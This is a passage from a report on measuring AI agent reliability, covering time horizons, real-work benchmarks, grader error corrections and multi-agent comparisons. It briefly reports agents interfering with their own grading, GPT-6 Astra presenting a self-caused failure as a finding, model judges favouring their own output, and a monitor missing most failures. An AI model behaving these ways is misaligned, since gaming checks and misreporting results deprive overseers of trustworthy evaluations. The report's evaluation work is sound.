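Reliability needs its own metrics because two models with equal accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developer can fix the cause or keep those tasks away from it. Neither remedy works for a model that fails on different tasks each time. A model can also do well on a benchmark and then fail when users phrase their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway if it always succeeded, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence. They consider this irrelevant in practice, arguing that models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

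The reply is convincing for models of equal accuracy, but the objection still has some force as accuracy rises. An agent with a mean success rate of $m$ can't have a true outcome consistency below $(2m-1)^2$. That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Outcome consistency therefore depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest, and it adds little on tasks that an agent has nearly mastered. Severity is still worth measuring on those tasks, because a 99% success rate doesn't show whether the remaining 1% are misplaced files or deleted databases.

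More consistency is not always better. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

### Time horizons

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so it can't by itself measure how large a job an agent can handle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

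METR first pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times, checks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

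where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, much like freelancers, so an employee who knows the code might need less time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

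An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the 27-hour tasks. If $\beta$ were 1, its 80% horizon on the curve would be a quarter of that, 6.75 hours, and its 99% horizon would be 16 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 50% success rate also combines tasks an agent fails every time with tasks it fails only sometimes. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore repeatable, which makes them easier to plan around than random ones.

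The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than their current level. At the start of 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the newer tasks have similar uncertainty, a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

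The larger limitation is that most of the tasks have a clear goal that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

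### Graded real work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether an agent's work is useful. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

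When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

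Better models don't necessarily account for the whole increase. In the July round, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

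The two tests use different work and different standards, so a horizon of 27 hours can be consistent with a score of 41.3% on projects with a median of 11.5 hours. Time horizons also assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. 新智元 reports that this holds in programming but did not hold across the index's projects. A horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do in 3D modelling.

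Scores for real work also depend on whether graders give partial credit. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric. In a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. Yet none of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. A report can earn most of the points and still need an expert to finish it, so a score with partial credit doesn't measure the share of work an agent can do alone.

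OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks delegated by the company's own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered more than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

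These figures reflect real demand, which a benchmark can't do, but they cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so the rise could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. In OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified the outcomes, and the analysis excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If those tasks fail more often than the rest, the published rates are too high.

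The September report also shows why evaluators should record interventions. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting those tasks as successes is reasonable when evaluating an assistant, but would greatly overstate what the agent can do alone.

### How reliable an unattended agent has to be

The success rate that an agent needs depends on whether anything can stop a bad output before it does harm. Suppose that the agent fails on a share $q$ of its tasks, that checks intercept a share $d$ of those failures, and that its operator can accept harm from a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks. The agent is good enough if

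$$q \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-d}.$$

If uncaught failures are limited to 1% of tasks, an agent without any checks must succeed 99% of the time. The required success rate falls to 96.7% if checks catch 70% of failures, and to 90% if they catch 90%.

A human reviewer is one such check. Software can also test the output or block a forbidden action, and an operator can delay a payment to leave time to cancel it. The operator can also use the agent's own confidence to send doubtful cases to a person and let the rest through. This requires good discrimination, the metric that had not improved on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

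Air Canada's chatbot had no check of this kind. It told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's advice and ordered it to pay damages.

When failures are severe and nothing can intercept them, the required success rate may be too high for ordinary tests to confirm. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to show. Their own τ-bench test had 130 standard runs per model. Even with no failures,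 the upper limit would be 2.3%, and somewhat higher in practice because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent.

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim holds only for a stated definition of failure, stated operating conditions and the exact system tested. After a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, developers have to retest the affected parts and restart the count of clean runs for those parts from zero.

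## Errors in the graders themselves

A success rate is calculated from a grader's verdicts, so it is only as accurate as the grader. For example, if the grader catches every failure, 300 runs without a recorded failure show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. If the grader catches half of the failures, the same runs show only that the agent fails less than 2% of the time.

### Tests, experts and model judges

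| Grader | What it receives | What it returns | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or state check | The finished code, or the state of a file or database | Pass or fail on each check | Fails valid work in an unexpected form, and passes faults that no check covers |
| Expert with a rubric | The output and a list of requirements | A mark for each requirement, often with a total | Overlooks faults, and may disagree with other experts |
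| Model as judge | The task, grading instructions, and the output or whole trace | A verdict or score, often with reasons | Misses faults, and may react to style or favour its own work |

A test compares the growth rate in the revenue report with a stored answer, so it catches the wrong year but might reject a correct answer written as "0.12" instead of "12%". An expert can check the report against the company's accounts, but this takes time. A model judge may pass the report without checking the year if the writing is fluent and the arithmetic is consistent.

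### Faulty tests

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, then edits the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. The other passes on the original code and should still pass, to check that the change broke nothing else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

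Three software engineers checked each problem in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but many faults remained. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

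In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original repair fixed three bugs, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them.

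The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for a model. But it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so an agent that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark, gives an earlier error estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

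OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced a parameter that the tests required. Leaked solutions make flawed tests more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet a hidden requirement that a better programmer would miss.

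State checks have similar problems if the expected answer is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) identified the 24 faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out of their τ-bench test. Such faults are common enough that buyers should not assume a published benchmark is sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI's latest reviews had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that too little information was public to judge four others.

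Agents have also sometimes interfered with their own grading, so evaluators need to prevent them from accessing the tests and answers. Epoch AI blocks network access during its SWE-bench runs and deletes the project's later version history, which contains the human-written fix.

Even sound tests cover only part of what makes code acceptable. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer might reject a change that passes every test because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or alters something unrelated. The maintainer might also accept a correct repair that fails a test because of a function's name. In Anthropic's November comparison, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. Grading on merge decisions is closer to real work than grading on tests, but these decisions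 are still judgements, and maintainers sometimes approve faulty changes.

### Experts and rubrics

An expert can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. Hong and colleagues give an example from Epoch AI's tests on real work, which people graded by hand. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check that only looked for a completed experiment and a stated conclusion would have passed the report.

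A rubric's total depends on how its author divides the work into requirements. If nine easy requirements and one essential one count equally, a useless report can score 90% by meeting only the easy ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that easier items may account for much of the leading models' 65% score, because the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

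Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Every model failed every remaining task, but that result partly reflects how the tasks were chosen.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 agent runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. Finding the faulty step is harder than deciding whether the final output is good enough, but this disagreement is still a reason to have more than one expert grade at least part of any sample.

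### From the observed rate to the true rate

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can correct the pass rate. Let $q$ now be the share of outputs that are actually good enough, $Se$ (the grader's sensitivity) the share of good outputs that it passes, and $Sp$ (its specificity) the share of bad outputs that it fails.

The passes come from two sources. Good outputs that the grader passes make up a share $q \cdot Se$ of the total, and bad outputs that it wrongly passes make up $(1-q)(1-Sp)$. The observed pass rate is therefore

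$$p = q \cdot Se + (1-q)(1-Sp) = (1-Sp) + q\,(Se+Sp-1).$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good work, fails 80% of bad work, and passes 70% of all outputs. The true share of good work is $(0.70+0.80-1)/(0.95+0.80-1) = 0.50/0.75$, or 66.7%. In a test of 1,000 outputs, the grader passed about 633 good ones and 67 bad ones.

With these error rates, the observed rate equals the true rate only at 80%. Below 80%, the observed rate is too high, so an agent with a true rate of 20% appears to succeed 35% of the time. Above 80%, it is too low, so a true rate of 95% appears as 91%. Differences between agents also shrink, so a real improvement of ten percentage points appears as 7.5.

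Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. For most true success rates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

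### What a human-graded sample can supply

A grader's error rates can be estimated from a sample of outputs that people have also assessed. Suppose experts judge 100 outputs good and 100 bad. If the grader fails 5 of the good ones and passes 20 of the bad ones, its estimated error rates are 5% on good outputs and 20% on bad ones.

The sample doesn't need the same mix of good and bad work as the test, because each rate is measured on only good or only bad outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by varying the mix. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method is more precise when the mix stays the same, but it was wrong by up to 14 points when the mix changed.

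A small sample does make the result less certain. If the test has $n$ outputs and the human-graded sample has $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-q)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{q^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right].$$

For a test of 1,000 outputs and the sample of 200, this gives a 95% interval of 66.7% plus or minus 6.4 points. Treating the grader as perfect would give 70% plus or minus 2.8 points, an interval that narrowly excludes the corrected estimate.

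Because the correction divides by $Se+Sp-1$, it magnifies errors in the observed rate more when the grader is weak. *Causal Judge Evaluation* examines a case where $Se+Sp-1$ is about 0.44, so an error of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 2.3 points.

If experts have to grade 200 outputs anyway, they could grade 200 random ones and leave the model out. In the example, that would give a margin of 6.5 points, so the model's 1,000 verdicts add almost nothing. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the margin would only fall to 5.2 points.

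Lee and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. Even with correction, none of the judges gave a more precise result than the same human labels used alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before correction can beat human grading alone.

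### When one correction does not fit every system

The correction assumes that the grader errs as often in the test as it did in the human-graded sample. That holds if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is good, but a model judge may also respond to the answer's length or style.

Suppose that two agents both have a true success rate of 66.7%, but the second agent's mistakes are more plausible, so the grader rejects only 60% of its bad work, compared with 80% of the first agent's. The observed success rates are 70% for the first agent and 76.7% for the second. If the evaluator corrects both using the grader's error rates on the first agent, the results are 66.7% and 75.6%. The correction increases the second agent's false lead from 6.7 points to 8.9.

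Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two small models that are now old, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Fiedler knew their true accuracies and could compare them with estimates based on a model judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's lead over Qwen came out as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

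| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

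In biology, the shared correction made an already wrong result much worse. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: $Se+Sp-1$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The judge's accuracy varied by subject as well as by model, so an error rate measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row, starts from the human grades for the model under test. If $\bar y$ is the pass rate that people gave in the sample, and $p_{\text{sample}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the judge's pass rates in the sample and the full test, the estimate is

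$$\hat q = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{sample}}).$$

When the judge is poor, the weight $\lambda$ approaches zero and the human result stays almost unchanged. The method avoids the very large errors of the shared correction, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a version of it generally more precise. But it needs a separate human-graded sample for every model, and in biology it still overstated Gemma's lead.

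Fiedler recommends that evaluators measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and make weaker claims when these values differ between models. This check can also miss problems. In mathematics, the two models' values differed by less than the margin of error, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner when the models were almost tied.

Evaluators don't always have the data to check a judge's error rates on every kind of item it grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. On a human-graded sample, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these error rates to correct for the judge's mistakes on 65,704 pairs. The sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so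 the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those.

The correction is also fragile when the outcome being counted is rare. If this judge had labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would have been 2.2%, but one more false match among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have reduced it to 0.9%.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Studies of model judges often report how frequently the judge agrees with an expert. That figure can be high by chance. If 90% of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything without reading it agrees with the expert 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

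$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement that would result if both graders gave their verdicts at random but kept their own overall pass rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the judge that passes everything.

The scientific-review judge agreed with the human labels on 152 of 164 pairs, so $p_o$ is 92.7%. People called 70 pairs similar and the judge called 64 similar. Random verdicts at those rates would agree with probability

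$$p_e = \frac{70}{164}\cdot\frac{64}{164} + \frac{94}{164}\cdot\frac{100}{164} = 0.516,$$

which makes kappa 0.85. That is strong agreement, but on short comments rather than on long records of what an agent did.

Whole traces can be much harder to judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge that monitored agents handling transactions in multi-turn conversations. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The study did not measure its false alarm rate, so kappa can't be calculated from the data. But suppose that 10% of conversations contain a failure and the judge catches a fifth of these without raising any false alarms. It would agree with the experts 92% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.31. If it also wrongly failed 5% of the good conversations, kappa would fall to 0.18.

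Such a judge would report a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%. The exact undercount is uncertain because the study measured detection for types of failure, not for individual turns. *Catching One in Five* estimates that about 200 human-labelled turns would be enough to correct the reported rate properly. Without them, a reported rate near zero is almost no evidence that failures are rare.

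Kappa also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% has a kappa of 0.77 when the true success rate is 66.7%. If the success rate rises to 95%, raw agreement rises from 90% to 94%, but kappa drops to 0.55, although the grader hasn't changed. Published kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and a developer who wants to correct a pass rate needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

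### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

Repeated grading reduces random mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of bad outputs, and its mistakes are independent from one reading to the next, a majority vote over five readings wrongly passes only 5.8% of them.

Shared mistakes remain. Suppose that the searcher in the revenue pipeline confuses a company's financial year with the calendar year, and a judge built on the same model does too. The judge will pass the wrong figure on all five readings. If a share $s$ of bad outputs contains mistakes of this kind, and the judge misses a share $e$ of the others, its specificity is

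$$Sp = (1-s)(1-e).$$

With $s$ at 15% and $e$ at 20%, specificity is 68%. Five readings raise it to 80%, but no number of readings can raise it above 85%.

A larger test doesn't correct a judge's bias toward agents built on its own model. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and the judge's sensitivity is 95% for both. If its specificity is 80% for the unrelated agent and 68% for the one built on its own model, their measured success rates are 65.0% and 69.8%. Adding tasks narrows the confidence intervals around both rates, which makes the false lead look more certain.

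A judge can also favour its own work without sharing a factual mistake. This is hard to establish, since a strong model may rate its output highly because the output is better. In Epoch AI's November 2026 study of real work, Hong avoided this problem by comparing the models' output with higher-quality human work, and found that the models still preferred their own.

More capable models may not be fairer graders. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

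A judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but different judges can still make the same mistakes. Fiedler repeated the biology comparison with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. It belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, one of the models it was grading, but its errors resembled those of Mistral Large. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, and both put Gemma 3 behind. The average of their raw results puts Gemma 3 behind by 12.1 points, when it was actually ahead by 4.8.

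## Measuring a team of agents against a single agent

With a reliable grader, the developer of the revenue pipeline can find out how often the pipeline's reports are right. That doesn't show whether using four agents was worthwhile, because one agent with the same tools might produce equally good reports for less money.

### Output, stages and coordination costs

Evaluators can measure three things about a pipeline. End-to-end success is how often the final output is correct. Stage success is how often each agent does its own part correctly. Coordination overhead is what working as a team adds: messages between agents, duplicated work, and extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that developers pay for).

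A stage's success rate depends on the inputs it receives. The analyst in the revenue pipeline succeeds 95% of the time on correct inputs. Suppose that in 1,000 real runs, it receives the right figures 880 times and calculates the right growth rate in 836 of those. In the other 120 runs the figures are wrong, but it notices the problem 12 times and gets them corrected. It therefore succeeds in 848 of the 1,000 runs, or 84.8%. Perfect arithmetic would fix at most 44 more runs, while better checking of the inputs could fix up to 108, so the developer could gain more by improving the checking.

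When the analyst agent calculates correctly from a wrong figure, evaluators must decide whether its step counts as a success. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2*, a guide for developers, recommends reading the traces to find steps that handled their input badly, often by comparing them with what a person would have done. A careful human analyst would probably check which year a revenue figure came from, so by that standard the agent's step is a failure too.

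Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on how well agents cope with bad information from others. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the lies. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, routing accuracy stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models.

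For coordination cost, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and action, that a team and a single agent take. If these are $T_{\text{team}}$ and $T_{\text{single}}$, and $S$ is the team's success rate, then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}}, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{S}{T_{\text{team}}/T_{\text{single}}}.$$

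In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a team with a lead agent averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent averaged 7.2, an overhead of 285%. The team succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, which gives it an efficiency of 0.12, compared with 0.466 for the single agent. The researchers also record the number of messages per turn and the similarity between agents' outputs, which is a sign of duplicated work.

Efficiency doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. A team that cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1% but takes four times as many turns scores 0.25, compared with 0.90 for the single agent. Yet the extra turns may be worthwhile if each failure sends a payment to the wrong account.

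### Giving the single agent the same budget

Teams usually use more computing power than a single agent, and extra computing can improve results by itself. Suppose a single agent solves a task 60% of the time and a team of three solves it 85% of the time. If a test can recognise a correct solution, the single agent could make three independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@3, is $1 - 0.4^3$, or 93.6%, which is higher than the team's 85%. A fair comparison therefore needs a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent with the same task, tools and computing budget as the team.

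When no test can identify the right answer, researchers often use self-consistency, where the model answers several times and its most common answer is used. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of budget-matched comparisons, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In one set of results, teams beat a single chain of reasoning in 42% of comparisons but beat self-consistency in only 25%. The self-consistency figures were the best scores from several entries, which biases that comparison against the teams.

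In another of its cases, automatically designed teams scored between 20.2% and 63.0% and cost between $427 and $9,239. The best team beat a single chain of reasoning by 14.5 points, but beat self-consistency by only 6. A single agent doesn't always do better on an equal budget, however. In one comparison with similar amounts of computation, two kinds of team beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

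*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) covers questions that require several linked facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, single agents did as well as teams or better in all three model families tested. The paper's explanation relies on a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is everything an agent has read, and $M$ is the message it writes from that for the next agent, then

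$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent's full context did, and a short message often contains less.

This is a good reason not to divide a question among agents when all the facts it needs fit in one agent's context. The argument is weaker when agents gather different facts, because their messages then add information that no single agent had. A summary can also help a model that overlooks details in a very long context, even though the summary contains less information.

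### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of which had three working agents.

| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their answers | 58% |
| Centralized | A lead agent assigns work, checks the results and combines them | 285% |
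| Decentralized | Agents debate with each other in rounds until they agree | 263% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange messages | 515% |

The independent arrangement is weaker than self-consistency because the system joins the answers without voting or checking for contradictions. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how well repeated attempts work when a system selects the best or most common answer.

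Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: financial analysis, web research, office tasks, planning in Minecraft, software repair and command-line work. GPT-5 was the strongest of the models, all of which have since been superseded. On four benchmarks, they ran all nine models in five arrangements, for 180 configurations. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, so the remaining eight models added 80 configurations, for a total of 260. Tools and task prompts were the same throughout.

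It is less clear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum total number of iterations, but their appendix allows at most 10 for the single agent, 27 for three agents debating for three rounds with three iterations per round, and 45 for three workers under a lead agent. The teams also took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns in practice. A team's gain in this study could therefore come partly from extra computing. Its losses are harder to explain this way, since the team did worse despite the extra turns.

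### Gains in finance and losses in planning

Every kind of team did better than the single agents on the financial tasks and worse on the planning tasks. In finance, single agents succeeded on an average of 34.9% of tasks and centralized teams on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In planning, success fell from 56.8% for single agents to 17.0% for independent teams, a relative loss of 70.0%.

Most changes on the other benchmarks were smaller. In web research, decentralized teams gained 9.2% but independent teams lost 35%. In software repair, all four arrangements did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. The overall mean was a loss of 0.3%, but that figure combines large gains with large losses, so it is a poor guide to any particular task.

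The traces suggest why finance and planning differ. Agents can research different aspects of a merger at the same time, while a single agent works through them one by one and may not look widely enough. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory.

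The revenue pipeline has both parallel and sequential steps. Several searchers could look up different companies at once, but the analyst can't calculate a growth rate until it has the figures.

### Two meanings of error amplification

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two different measures. The task-level measure compares the failure rates of a team and its single-agent baseline. If $P$ is the success rate, then

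$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}.$$

A value above 1 means that the team fails more often than the single agent. Centralized teams raised the failure rate by 66% on the planning benchmark (0.718/0.432 = 1.66) and cut it by 43% on the finance benchmark (0.369/0.651 = 0.57).

The trace-level measure is supposed to capture the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. Each arrangement has a single value for all benchmarks:

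| Arrangement | Task-level, finance | Task-level, planning | Trace-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | about 0.69 | 1.92 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 0.57 | 1.66 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 0.60 | 1.55 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 0.61 | 1.51 | 5.1 |

The often-repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times comes from the last column. That number can't be a ratio of task failure rates. Across the study's four original benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of 1/0.534, or 1.87. The independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the task-level values at about 1.1 to 1.3. In finance, independent teams failed less often than single agents.

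Kim and colleagues don't give enough detail for a reader to reproduce the figure of 17.2. They describe it as an estimate from the tokens in the traces and give a 95% confidence interval of 14.3 to 20.1, but no formula. They explain how they labelled tokens as unique to one agent, shared between agents or contradictory, but not how those labels relate to the 17.2.

The 17-fold increase in errors also fits poorly with the study's other results. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the study reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent. When Kim and colleagues measured factual errors directly, independent teams made 4.6% more than single agents, while teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer on average. These results support the view that checking reduces errors, but not that errors increase 17-fold without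 it.

The trace-level measure also does not predict success well. In a regression relating success rates to features of the models, tasks and teams, the measure's coefficient was not significant (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the number of tools was not significant either (p = 0.332), although it was in an earlier version with four benchmarks.

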